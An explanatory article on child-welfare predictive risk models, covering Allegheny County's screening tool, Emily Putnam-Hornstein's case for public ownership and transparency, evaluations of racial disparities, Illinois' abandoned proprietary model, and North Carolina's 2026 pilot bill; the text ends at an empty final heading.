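# Emily Putnam-Hornstein's argument for public ownership and transparency of child-welfare risk models

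## What does the Allegheny tool do, and what was Putnam-Hornstein's part in it?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (the Allegheny tool) is a predictive risk model, a statistical formula fitted to past administrative records. It estimates how likely a child is to be later removed from home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the tool since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a professor of social work at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, designed it with Rhema Vaithianathan, a social scientist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, and a small team. Putnam-Hornstein is associated with the argument that public agencies should own such models and open them to inspection.

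### The hotline

When a teacher, neighbor or relative calls a child-abuse hotline with a worry about a child, the staff either screen the report in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. In an investigation, a caseworker visits the home to see the children and question the parents, and the children may be removed. Screening out spares the family an investigation, but if the caller was right, the child may remain in danger.

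Pennsylvania law recognizes two kinds of report. Child protective services (CPS) reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must start an investigation within 24 hours. General protective services (GPS) reports concern a risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and hotline staff may screen them in or out. GPS reports made up about 82 percent of the total after October 2019, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023). The tool applies only to GPS reports (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). Before the tool was introduced, staff screened out a little over half of them.

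### How Putnam-Hornstein came to the project

Putnam-Hornstein earned a doctorate in social welfare from Berkeley in 2010, spent nine years on the social-work faculty of the University of Southern California, and has held the North Carolina chair since 2020, according to her curriculum vitae (Putnam-Hornstein, 2023). Since 2013 she has also co-directed the Children's Data Network, a research group in Southern California that links records from public agencies.

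Her interest in hotlines starts with the number of calls they receive. A third of American children become the subject of an investigation at some point, and in an interview for the Center for Health Journalism's *Can big data help prevent child abuse and neglect?* (2019), she doubted that so many are in enough danger to need the child-welfare system. She argued that the volume of calls makes it hard to pick out the children who do need protection. She said risk modeling is "not a crystal ball" and claimed only that it would make decisions slightly better at the margin.

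Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had already worked together in 2013, with Tim Dare of the University of Auckland, on a predictive risk model for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. In 2014 Allegheny County invited proposals for making better use of its linked records. The Irish Examiner's *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, a reprint of an American magazine article, traces this request to a series of deaths in families that the hotline had screened out. In one case, two brothers, aged seven and four, died after a fire in 2011 while their mother was at work. The county had received many calls about the family and had investigated none of them.

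Fifteen teams answered the county's invitation. Vaithianathan led the winning consortium, which included Putnam-Hornstein, Dare, and Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley. Dare and Gambrill later wrote the project's ethical review. Putnam-Hornstein describes her role as co-investigator from September 2014 to June 2016. The county has since given her two contracts for technical and statistical support, which total $225,000 and run to 2025, so she speaks about the tool as a developer whom its owner has continued to pay.

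### From a call to a score

The screener first takes down what the caller knows and looks up the children, their parents, the alleged perpetrator, and other adults in the home. Allegheny already had an unusual data warehouse that joins records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation, mental-health and drug treatment, and public benefits. Screeners could search it by hand, but they had little time to read it all and no common rule for weighing what they found.

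The screener then enters a personal rating of risk and safety and clicks an icon to run the tool. Within seconds, a score from 1 to 20 appears on a colored bar. The screener and supervisor discuss the case, and the supervisor decides. An investigator who takes on the case never sees the score. In April 2017, about a tenth of reports produced no score because the county had no more than basic demographic details on anyone involved.

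Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and three colleagues explain the tool's calculations in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They built the first version from 76,964 records dated April 2010 to April 2014. Each record is one child in one report, so a call about three children counts three times, though press accounts call the records allegations. For every record, the team assembled more than 800 variables, such as days in jail, the number of earlier reports and the share of the past year on food stamps. They kept the 112 that best predicted what happened next. The formula multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The county left race out because it added little accuracy, though the developers conceded that other variables,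 such as criminal history, are highly correlated with race.

The first version contained two such formulas. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. The other estimated the chance of a new report about the same child within two years (a re-referral) if staff screened the original report out.

The score ranks children by these probabilities. Each step on the scale holds five percent of the records, so a child with a score of 20 is in the top five percent for estimated risk. Even in the highest of the county's four risk bands, only about 22 percent of children were in foster care at some point in the next two years, compared with just under 2 percent in the lowest band.

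Screeners saw only the highest score for the whole report. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), an update that Putnam-Hornstein also signed, gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screen shows 15.

When the removal score was high enough (18 or more, by the county's later account), the tool displayed the label "mandatory screen-in." The county set the threshold to catch as many as possible of the families in which abuse had killed or nearly killed a child, and about a quarter of all reports met it. Despite the label, a supervisor could override the screen-in and record the reason, and staff investigated only 61 percent of these reports over the life of the first version, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions*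 (2019).

### The finding behind the tool

The developers also ran the formula on old reports and compared its scores with the staff's decisions. This comparison became the main public argument for the tool. Hurley (2018), in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, the original of the reprinted article, reported that staff had screened in 48 percent of the families the formula rated lowest-risk and screened out 27 percent of those it rated highest-risk.

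The second figure is better supported, since the county's own documents put it at about one in four. For the lowest-risk group, the county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* repeats the 48 percent, but a table in the 2017 methodology document gives 24 percent. The *Frequently-Asked Questions* does not define "lowest-risk" precisely enough to reconcile the two.

"Risk" here also means the model's own estimate of risk, so the comparison mainly shows that staff decisions differed from the model's scores. The later removals only partly support the model, because staff had investigated three quarters of the top band and a quarter of the bottom one, and being investigated makes a removal more likely. A harder test uses calls that came more than 50 days before a child's death or near-death from abuse. The developers could score 18 of these calls. Half scored 15 or higher for removal, compared with 30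 percent of all records, which is better than chance but based on very few cases.

### A call that scored 19

Hurley followed one report from beginning to end. On the Wednesday after Thanksgiving 2016, a preschool teacher called about a three-year-old girl who had described a man bleeding and shaking on the bathroom floor. The teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died of an overdose in the home.

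The screener, Timothy Byrne, searched the database and found allegations going back to 2008, including drug use, domestic violence and medical neglect. Investigators had substantiated none of them. The new report did not meet the legal minimum for sending a caseworker, and Byrne entered "low risk" and "no safety threat." He then ran the tool, which returned a score of 19. He and his supervisor screened the case in for investigation.

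The caseworker, Emily Lankes, found little furniture and no beds in the home, but there was food in the refrigerator. The three children told her they had no worries about their mother's care. Lankes then could not reach the mother for two months. In February the mother's treatment center told Lankes that the mother had failed her last three drug tests. The county obtained emergency custody that day and removed the children. The two youngest later went to live with their fathers, and the eldest with a great-grandfather.

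The case shows how a score can change a decision. It is weaker evidence that the score was right, because the formula predicts removal, and the removal could hardly have happened without the investigation that the score prompted. Hurley had access to the county's files and procedures for 18 months but could not establish what in the family's history had produced the score of 19. He inferred from the case records that the likely reasons were the mother's drug arrests, the fathers' criminal histories and the children's diagnoses.

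### Later versions

The county replaced the first version at the end of 2018, and Vaithianathan and colleagues explained why the new one predicted only removal. A high re-referral score could mean only that angry relatives in a custody dispute kept calling. Racial disparities were also largest at the reporting stage, so a formula that predicted future reports overrepresented Black children. Screeners often did not find the high-scoring cases worth investigating. When the team checked the scores against hospital records of injuries, the re-referral formula added nothing to the removal formula.

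The developers acknowledged that because removal is a decision made within the child-welfare system, a formula that predicts it may reflect the system's habits instead of the danger to the child. The county responded that a judge orders removals, with lawyers for every side. The developers also compared the scores with hospital records. Children in high-risk reports had 1.46 times the odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury, but the link was weaker for Black children (1.23) than for others (1.60). As a check, the developers tested whether the score also predicted cancer, which it should not. The link to cancer was not statistically significant overall, but it was among non-Black children (1.68 times the odds). The hospital data therefore support the claim that the score tracks real harm, but do not prove it.

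The county also changed the data the tool used. It dropped public-benefit records, because the current data no longer matched those behind the first version, and added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the allegation in the current call. The developers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen child who later went into foster care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would score 50 percent. They originally published a figure of about 77 percent for the first version. They then found that siblings had been divided between the records used to build the formula and those used to test it, which inflated the result, and the county revised the figure to 70 percent. The second version reached 76 percent.

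It is harder to establish which version is in use today. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives no version number and does not mention that the tool is only for GPS reports. It describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years," which is broader than removal. An older county page, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), covers the tool only through Version 2. A more detailed research summary, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in April 2024, describes the tool as being only for GPS reports, gives the outcome as court-ordered removal within two years, and labels scores from as early as July 2019 "V3."

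Under the rules in that summary, the default is to screen in when the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, and to screen out when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. In early 2019 the low-risk rule was much narrower, requiring a score under 11 and no child younger than 12. Supervisors may override either default and regularly do.

Whoever controls the formula decides which records count against a family, which outcome stands for danger, and what score makes an investigation the default. Allegheny County has changed the records and the outcome since 2016, but the score that makes an investigation the default is still 18. Families can't opt out of being scored, so the agency that sends the caseworker has to be able to justify each of these choices, which requires being able to inspect the formula. The county was able to drop the re-referral formula after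 screeners and hospital records cast doubt on it. If the model had been proprietary, a vendor would have owned the formula, and the county would have needed the vendor's consent to change it. The vendor could also have kept the formula secret from the county, which might then never have learned that it needed changing.

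## Why should a public agency own the model, explain it and have it reviewed?

The case for public control of a predictive risk model is that the agency should own the model, publish how it works, commission an ethical review, and let outsiders measure its effects. Putnam-Hornstein took part in all of this in Allegheny County, but other people made the best-known statements of the case. Hurley wrote in The New York Times Magazine in January 2018 that the tool "is owned by the county" and that its "workings are public." In the same article, Erin Dalton, a county official, warned against private algorithms. Putnam-Hornstein's own support for public control shows mainly in the projects she joined and the reports she signed.

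### Ownership

An agency that owns the model can inspect and correct the formula whose results it has to justify. Child Welfare Monitor's *A potentially lifesaving algorithm in Allegheny County, PA*, a blog post in favor of the tool, repeats Hurley's point and contrasts Allegheny's tool with a product that had failed to flag children who later died.

Allegheny County helped decide what its model was for, which it could not have done if it had bought a finished product. According to the county's web page on the tool, county staff and the researchers who won the 2014 tender spent months considering possible uses before they settled on the hotline. They could have chosen to score every child at birth instead. Philanthropies, including the Richard King Mellon Foundation and Casey Family Programs, provided part of the money, so the project did not depend on a vendor that had to earn back its costs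 through license fees.

The county states explicitly in its documents that it owns the data. The evidence that it also owns the formula is Hurley's statement and the county's conduct, since it has replaced the model and changed its inputs without any public dispute over rights.

The argument also assumes that the agency has staff who can tell when the formula has gone wrong. Without them, it gains little from ownership. Allegheny had run its data warehouse since 1998, and its analysts planned weekly reports on the tool and visits to the hotline during the first weeks. The county still kept paying the designers for technical support. A smaller county could own the same formula and depend almost completely on its developers. Allegheny has tried to help other jurisdictions that are considering such models, and its newer web page describes the technical assistance it gives them.

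### Open documentation

If nobody outside the agency has seen a formula, families cannot challenge it and researchers cannot check it for errors. The county said it invited the writer Virginia Eubanks into the agency for the sake of rigor, transparency and accountability, though it later disputed her account of the tool.

Allegheny County released the first public documents about the tool in March 2017, seven months after the launch. These were three reports, consisting of the development report that Putnam-Hornstein had co-written, the ethical review and the county's reply. The methodology for the second version came out in spring 2019, also a few months after launch, as part of an eight-document package. In an appendix, Vaithianathan and colleagues listed that version's variables and their weights, so readers could see which records raised or lowered a score.

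The county held public meetings before the launch, where advocates could talk to the researchers and officials. Attendees could object to the idea of the tool, but they did not yet have the published report to check the tool's details. The underlying records are confidential, although researchers may apply to the county for data with the names removed.

Publication also helps only if the documents are accurate, and two of the county's statements conflict on an important point. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), officials wrote that the score should never override a worker's judgment about whether to investigate. According to the county's web page, a call whose score reaches the "mandatory screen-in" level "must be investigated." Actual practice fell between the two, because supervisors could override the label and often did. A parent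 who read only one of these documents would have misunderstood how much a high score mattered.

### Ethical review

An agency could own a model and publish all its weights and still be wrong to use it. An ethical review is supposed to decide whether the agency should use the model, so reviewers must be free to reject it.

Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies, reviewed Allegheny's plan before the launch, working from two papers that the designers had written in early 2016. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argued that a model should be judged by whether it does better than the decisions the county would otherwise make. Any model will rate some safe children as high-risk and miss some children who are in danger, but hotline staff make both kinds of error too. Dare and Gambrill held that predictive risk models are more accurate than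 both checklists and experienced professionals.

They also considered the models more transparent, because an assessor can measure how often a model is wrong. This is narrower than the transparency most parents would want, since an error rate does not explain why a particular family scored 19.

The families had not agreed to this use of their records, and Dare and Gambrill doubted that any consent procedure could work. They thought the county could proceed without consent because the tool would score a family only after someone had called the hotline. A call, unlike a birth, gives the county some reason to look into a family. Waiting for a call also limits the number of people whose records the tool searches. A diligent screener could already look up the same information by hand.

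The reviewers accepted that the records might be racially biased. They reported that Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as White children to have some contact with the child-welfare system. They compared the tool with predictive policing, in which past stops and arrests of young Black men can lead to more stops and arrests. They argued that a high hotline score instead leads to a home visit, where a caseworker can discover that the score was wrong, and that any intervention is meant to help the family.

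The contrast with policing is the most disputable step in the review. An investigation can end in the removal of a child, as it did in the case Hurley followed, and the reviewers acknowledged that contact with child protection can burden families. If families experience an investigation as a punishment, the contrast is much weaker.

Dare and Gambrill attached conditions to their approval:

- Staff should learn how often the tool errs and how to avoid seeing only the evidence that confirms a score.
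- Only trained people who need the score should have access to it.
- The county should have rules for using information about relatives and other people who are not the main concern of a call.
- It should monitor the tool continuously and offer families services that work.
- It must not treat the tool as a chance to cut spending on child protection.

They compared predicting risk better without providing effective services to diagnosing more cases of asthma and then doing nothing useful about them. Overall, they concluded that declining to use the most accurate measure would itself raise serious ethical issues, and the county quoted this conclusion in its reply.

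The county agreed with this conclusion and met several of the conditions by giving staff three hours of training, restricting access to the scores and hiring two outside evaluators. But it said consent and the use of other people's information were not relevant concerns, because screeners could already see the data. The reviewers had made a similar point about access but still asked for rules.

The county's response on home visits was also mixed. The designers had found that racial disparities were smaller when staff had to visit a family before making the screening decision, as they did for children under seven. The county lowered the age cutoff, so mandatory visits covered fewer children, but it gave staff more freedom to order visits for children of any age.

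### Were the reviewers independent?

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that argues agencies take too many children from their parents, objects that the reviewers had ties to the designers. Both reviewers did belong to the winning consortium, and Dare had also worked on the New Zealand model. The county omits both from the list of the winning team on its web page and calls their analysis independent. The review relies on Dare's own work from 2013 to assess whether risk models meet the World Health Organization's principles for screening programs.

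None of this refutes the review's arguments, which anyone can read and test. But an ethical review should come from people outside the project, so the county cannot fairly present this one as an outside endorsement. The county later chose different reviewers for the risk model in Hello Baby, its program for families with newborns. They were Michael Veale of University College London and Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research center at the University of Chicago, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020).

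### Public evaluation

A model can predict accurately and still not help if staff ignore it or if it leads them to focus on the wrong families. The developers' accuracy tests don't measure whether it helps. An evaluation has to compare what happened with the tool to what would have happened without it, and the public has more reason to trust the result if the evaluators have no stake in it.

In 2016, Putnam-Hornstein's Children's Data Network received a grant to build a trial model in California from child-protection records alone. The researchers compared it with Structured Decision Making, a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 74.9 percent of the children the model placed in the top 7 percent for risk entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the checklist rated as very high risk.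 This is evidence that the model ranked children's risk better, but the comparison didn't test how caseworkers would have used the scores. California later gave up its plans for such a tool, partly over concerns about racial equity.

Allegheny County began a separate tender for evaluators in 2015. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, studied how staff used the tool, and Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University studied its effects. Neither had built the tool, though the county chose and hired both. The county expected results in 2017 but published the Hornby Zeller report in January 2018 and the Stanford evaluation in April 2019. By then it had replaced the version that Stanford evaluated.

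The 2019 Stanford study used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and looks for a break when the change occurs. The study followed cases for 17 months after the launch. It suggested that screen-in decisions became more accurate, especially for White children, but the data were too limited to detect many effects reliably. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also published the 2023 evaluation, which found that the county started 20 percent fewer ongoing cases from GPS reports. Cases from CPS reports, which the tool does not affect, fell by a similar proportion, so the tool may not have caused the drop.

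The most detailed study of race comes partly from the tool's designers. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, analyzed 79,725 GPS reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as White if it involved a White child and no Black children. Their basic measure is the change in the gap between the two groups:

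(Black rate after launch − White rate after launch) − (Black rate before − White rate before)

Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6 points, among reports scored 18 to 20, which suggests that the default to investigate mattered more than the score alone.

For removals, the team added CPS reports as a comparison group. If some other county policy had narrowed the racial gap, the gap should have narrowed among CPS reports too. Using this comparison, the team estimated that the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent.

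The size of the effect varies considerably between studies:

| Study | Evaluators | Reduction in screening gap | Reduction in removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) | Outside the design team | 32% | 100%, within 180 days of the report |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2023 draft | Two of three designed the tool | 46% | 73%, among investigated reports |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2026 article | Two of three designed the tool | 31%, or 48% after adjusting for risk score and other factors | 48% to 51%, among all GPS reports |

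The three removal figures measure somewhat different things, so they are not strictly comparable, but they agree in direction. Because the outside evaluators' results agree too, the designers' involvement is less likely to explain the result. But the county's 2024 research summary uses the 2023 draft, in which the gap for the highest-risk reports fell by 83 percent, rather than the published article, in which it fell by 65 percent.

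The article also shows that the overall screening gap between Black and White children dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again over time, although the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted. After the launch, staff were about 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to screen in Black children than White children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, compared with about 9 to 10 points before it.

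A smaller gap would be no improvement if the county had narrowed it by investigating more White families without good reason. To check, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the screened-out reports that were followed by a child's removal within six months. These apparent misses fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports for White children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black children. Investigations without a later removal also became less common overall, but more common among the highest-risk reports. This check counts a removal as proof that a child was in danger, an assumption also built into the tool. The researchers conceded that courts and caseworkers can remove children wrongly, but argued that the tool was unlikely to have changed how often this happens.

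Besides their work for the county, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclosed interests in Social Data Analytics Ltd, a data analysis consulting company. Rittenhouse and colleagues stated in an earlier draft that nobody had commissioned the analysis. The designers still have a professional and financial interest in good results, so their article is not an independent audit.

Stronger evidence about such models comes from a randomized trial of a different tool in Larimer County, Colorado (Grimon and Mills 2022). Giving staff access to the score reduced both children's hospitalizations for injuries and racial disparities in contact with child protection. But only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency there were Black, so the trial is weaker evidence about racial disparities in a place like Allegheny, where about half of all reports involve a Black child.

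### Putnam-Hornstein's case in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Putnam-Hornstein testified before the North Carolina House Oversight Committee, which was examining the death of Dominique Moody, a six-year-old from Charlotte who weighed 27 pounds when she died. According to States Newsroom's *NC lawmakers hammer state, county officials following 'horrific' abuse death of six-year-old* (2026), she told legislators that agencies often realize only after a serious injury or death that they already had the critical information. She presented risk models as a way to connect such details.

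She also argued that a state does not need an unusual data warehouse like Allegheny's. WSOC-TV's *Local leaders face questions over child abuse death in Charlotte* (2026) quotes her as saying that the tools "do not require perfect data." She pointed out that Los Angeles uses only child-welfare records. She led a $375,000 pilot there from 2019 to 2022.

According to the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Oversight Members Press Mecklenburg County Officials for Answers*, Putnam-Hornstein said that evaluations had found reductions in both racial disparities and child deaths. The evidence for reduced disparities is reasonably good. The claim about deaths goes further than the studies described here, because her own 2026 article does not examine deaths and the Colorado result concerns injuries.

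Putnam-Hornstein was also confident that a model would have flagged Dominique's case. That is plausible, since the county had received 13 allegations about Dominique, but it is less clear that a flag would have saved her, because a caseworker had already recommended removing her from the home and a supervisor had overruled the recommendation. Putnam-Hornstein did not present a model as enough on its own. In WFAE's *Child welfare expert* (2026), a radio interview later that month, she also called for better-trained staff. She supported a legislative proposal to escalate certain cases for closer scrutiny and suggested that a model could select them, so that counties would not have to track them by hand.

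NCCPR (2026) opposes her proposal and would prefer a team that re-examines whether each foster child needs to be in care. The group describes predictive risk modeling as an algorithm that advises caseworkers on which families to investigate and which children to remove. The part about removing children does not apply to Allegheny, where the score informs only the screening decision.

The press reports and the committee's summary of her testimony do not mention who would own a North Carolina model, whether the state would publish the formula or who would review its ethics. She did not raise these questions in the WFAE interview either. Of the four parts, only evaluation remains in her case. She cited evaluations to the legislators, and in the 2026 article she and her co-authors warned that other jurisdictions should not expect Allegheny's results without further evaluation.

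## Why did Illinois drop a private model, and do newer contracts secure public control?

Illinois stopped using a proprietary model in December 2017 because its child-welfare director thought the model predicted badly. The vendors had also kept the formula secret, which made the scores hard to explain or check. Public ownership would have reduced that secrecy, but would not have corrected the errors in the state's own records. In 2026, North Carolina legislators and the federal government promoted new risk models without expressly requiring agencies to own or publish the formula.

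### What Illinois bought

Rapid Safety Feedback came from Hillsborough County, Florida, where the nonprofit Eckerd Connects won a contract in 2012 to oversee child-welfare services. Eckerd used records of past cases to identify children who could return to their parents only if caseworkers watched the family closely, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. Florida later adopted the product statewide, and other states bought it.

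In Illinois, the product scored children from 1 to 100 after someone reported abuse to the state hotline. To produce the scores, Eckerd and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, searched the electronic files of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services. Jackson and Marx (2017) reported in the Chicago Tribune that the department had publicly described the score as the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years. The formula could use a parent's criminal or drug history and whether the child lived with one parent or two. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* explained that parents and caseworkers could not learn exactly which facts raised a score, or by how much, because the formula was proprietary.

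George Sheldon, who became the department's director in 2015 after a series of child deaths, made the product central to his promised reforms. He had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes an earlier Tribune story that put the contract at $375,000. The figure usually given is $366,000, which is what the vendors had billed by the time Illinois withdrew.

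No other company had a chance to bid. In July 2017, two months after Sheldon resigned, state inspectors found that the department had committed mismanagement by processing no-bid contracts as grants, according to Edgar County Watchdogs' *OEIG slams DCFS and former director George Sheldon* (2017). A Tribune passage that a reader posted under Miller's article explains that calling the arrangement a grant let the department avoid the state's bidding rules, so nobody could tell whether a local company would have done the same work for less.

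A competitive tender like Allegheny's would have let Illinois compare vendors' prices and claims. In its contract submissions, Eckerd had called its results in Hillsborough County "remarkable." Erin Dalton, the Allegheny official, said agency leaders can "easily be sold a bill of goods" because they lack the expertise to evaluate such products. But a tender would not by itself have made the formula public, since a state can invite bids and still choose a proprietary model.

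### What did a score of 90 mean?

The Tribune obtained the department's internal data under the state's public-records law. The model had assigned more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or higher probability of death or injury. For 369 of them, all under nine, the assigned probability was 100 percent.

If these were real probabilities, the expected number of children killed or seriously injured within two years would be at least:

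(4,100 − 369) × 0.90 + 369 × 1.00 ≈ 3,700

For comparison, the federal government counted 1,670 deaths from child abuse and neglect nationwide in 2015. The Illinois figure also includes serious injuries, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how implausible the scores were as probabilities. A model is well calibrated when its percentages match what happens, so that about 90 of every 100 children scored at 90 percent risk come to harm.

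Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases in which children had died or suffered severe maltreatment, and were never meant as probabilities. Eckerd called the wording on the department's portal confusing and said it had corrected it as soon as someone pointed out the problem. Its spokesman, Douglas Tobin, conceded that "we could have done a better job with that language," the Associated Press (2017) reported.

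A score can rank children usefully without being a probability, as Allegheny's does. Eckerd also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analyzed over two years, so only a small group received high scores.

But this defense also makes the product less informative. A caseworker who learns that a child resembles past victims still needs to know how often such children come to harm, and Eckerd did not give that figure in its reply. The department had told the public that the score measured the risk of death or severe injury, but its supplier later said this was wrong.

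The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers, according to the Tribune. Eckerd said it recommended giving the scores to experienced staff trained in the model, who could review a case with the caseworker, rather than directly to front-line staff.

The tool also missed children who died. Semaj Crosby, 17 months old, was found dead under a couch in her home in April 2017. The department had investigated her family at least ten times and was still providing services, but she had no high-risk score. Itachi Boyle, another child under two who died after several investigations, had no high-risk score either.

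These deaths are serious failures, but a few cases cannot establish how well the tool ranked 150,000 other children. Deaths and severe injuries are also so rare that even an excellent model would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 150 of the 150,000 children later died or suffered a serious injury. Even if a model placed all 150 among its 4,100 highest scores, 3,950 of its alerts, or 96 percent, would be false alarms. The alerts would still be valuable, because children in that group would be about 37 times as likely to come to such harm as the average child. But staff would need to understand that most of them were not in mortal danger, and a label of "100 percent" conveys the opposite.

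### Did secrecy end the contract?

Beverly "B.J." Walker, Sheldon's successor, told the Tribune that the program ended because it "didn't seem to be predicting much." The Chronicle of Social Change inferred three causes from the Tribune's reporting (the large number of alerts, the missed deaths and the no-bid award) but did not list secrecy as one.

The claim about secrecy comes from Hurley's New York Times Magazine article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted. Hurley wrote that Illinois stopped using the model "in part" because Eckerd and Mindshare refused to reveal details of the formula, even after the deaths of children it had not flagged. He did not attribute this to a named official. His account is compatible with Walker's, but in hers poor prediction was the main reason and secrecy was at most a contributing one.

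Morisy (2016) filed a public-records request, *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, asking the department for the software, the data used to build the model, any validation studies, the contracts and recent examples of inputs and scores. The department sent a response letter and two redacted contracts, one for each of two fiscal years, but no evidence that the tool worked. It may have withheld the formula or a validation study, or it may never have had them.

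The Tribune learned more by obtaining the scores and examining particular children's cases. Its reporters found data-entry errors in the Crosby and Boyle cases, and found that the system often failed to link a child's record to investigations of siblings or of other adults in the home. They exposed these failures without seeing the formula, which suggests that public access to scores and outcomes can matter as much as access to a model's weights.

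### What would public ownership have changed?

If Illinois had owned the formula, its analysts could have established what a score of 90 meant before any caseworker saw one. They could have corrected Semaj Crosby's file, run the formula again and seen whether the errors explained her low score. They could also have asked a university to validate the model. Eckerd said the department had acknowledged multiple errors in its data and that accurate data would have produced different results, but the department could not check that claim itself without the formula.

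The department's records needed fixing, whoever owned the model. After Walker's decision, the department began changing how it indexes and links investigations, which would have helped any model. It also considered seeking a change in the law so that it could keep records of past unproven allegations. That is more contentious, because those records could give a model more history to work with but could also let a false report count against a family for years.

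Public ownership also doesn't solve the problem that deaths are rare. The Allegheny team predicted removals from home instead of deaths, but it still had very few deaths and near-deaths to test its scores against.

Staffing is another limit. ASPE, a planning and evaluation office in the federal Department of Health and Human Services, found that agencies lacked the staff to develop or maintain such models themselves but worried about losing control if they hired a contractor.

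### North Carolina's pilot

In June 2026, when Putnam-Hornstein testified in favor of risk models, the North Carolina House unanimously approved Senate Bill 280. Under the bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Dominique Moody Act* (2026), the state's Division of Social Services would have piloted a "State-validated" model that sorted children into risk tiers, using it in at least two of four areas: hotline screening, supervision of investigations, supervision of in-home cases, and quality reviews. Staff could not have relied on the model alone to screen a report, substantiate an allegation, remove a child or deny a family services.

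Several clauses address problems that arose in Illinois, though each has limits:

| Subject | Requirement in the June 17 text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers must build and validate the model on North Carolina's own child-welfare records | Whether anyone must correct errors in those records first |
| Infrastructure | The model must run entirely on the state's own systems | Whether a vendor may own the software and hide the formula |
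| Changes | The model may not adapt in operation without the division's express authorization | Whether the division can make changes that a vendor opposes |
| Validation | The model must undergo tests against deaths and near-deaths | Who does the testing, and how well the model must perform |
| Equity | Analysts must check performance by race and ethnicity | What happens if they find a disparity |
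| Reports | The division must report yearly to legislators on accuracy, equity, the number of flagged cases and their outcomes | How many children came to harm without a flag |

The reporting clause would have shown how often children flagged as high-risk actually came to harm, the figure missing from Eckerd's reply. That count would have left out children the model did not flag, such as Semaj Crosby. A separate clause would have required the model's accuracy and equity results to be published on a public website in a yearly report, starting in 2028. The accuracy results might reveal cases the model missed, but the bill does not specify which figures the division must report.

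The bill does not expressly give the state ownership of the model or require a published formula or an ethical review. It allows for a "contracted vendor" and requires the division to invite proposals or otherwise procure the model under state purchasing law. It sets aside $250,000 to build the model and $430,000 a year from 2027–28 to maintain and operate it. Most of the money was for upkeep, and ownership would have affected whether the state could move that work to another company.

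A federal rule might have filled part of this gap. The bill allowed the division to use money from Title IV-E, the main federal source of foster-care funding. Under *Software and ownership rights* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a state's contracts must give it all ownership rights in software and documentation developed with the federal funds the rule covers. Guidance from the federal Administration for Children and Families exempts off-the-shelf products, which the vendor still owns, but the child-welfare agency owns any modifications paid for with federal money. The bill's reference to a "customized build" suggests state ownership, but only if the state used the relevant federal funds. Even then, the rule would not have required the state to publish anything.

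Legislators also had on file the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* from the think tank FREOPP. On the question of who will own the model, it says that public agencies should keep ownership of "policies, implementation decisions, and accountability for outcomes." That list omits the model's formula, so an agency could meet this standard while using a model it had no right to inspect, as long as it accepted the blame when the model failed. However, the FAQ also recommends transparency and independent evaluations.

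The Senate took no action on the bill containing the pilot, and the budget Governor Josh Stein signed on July 7 included only parts of the bill. The budget funded six state employees to review high-risk cases and some training for caseworkers but left out the risk model, according to Carolina Journal's *NC budget funds key Dominique Moody reforms*. Representative Allen Chesser, a leading sponsor, blamed a lack of time and said he would keep pursuing changes. In WFAE's *Q&A* (2026), however, he named a new training model as "the one piece" missing from the budget and did not mention predictive modeling.

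### The federal grants

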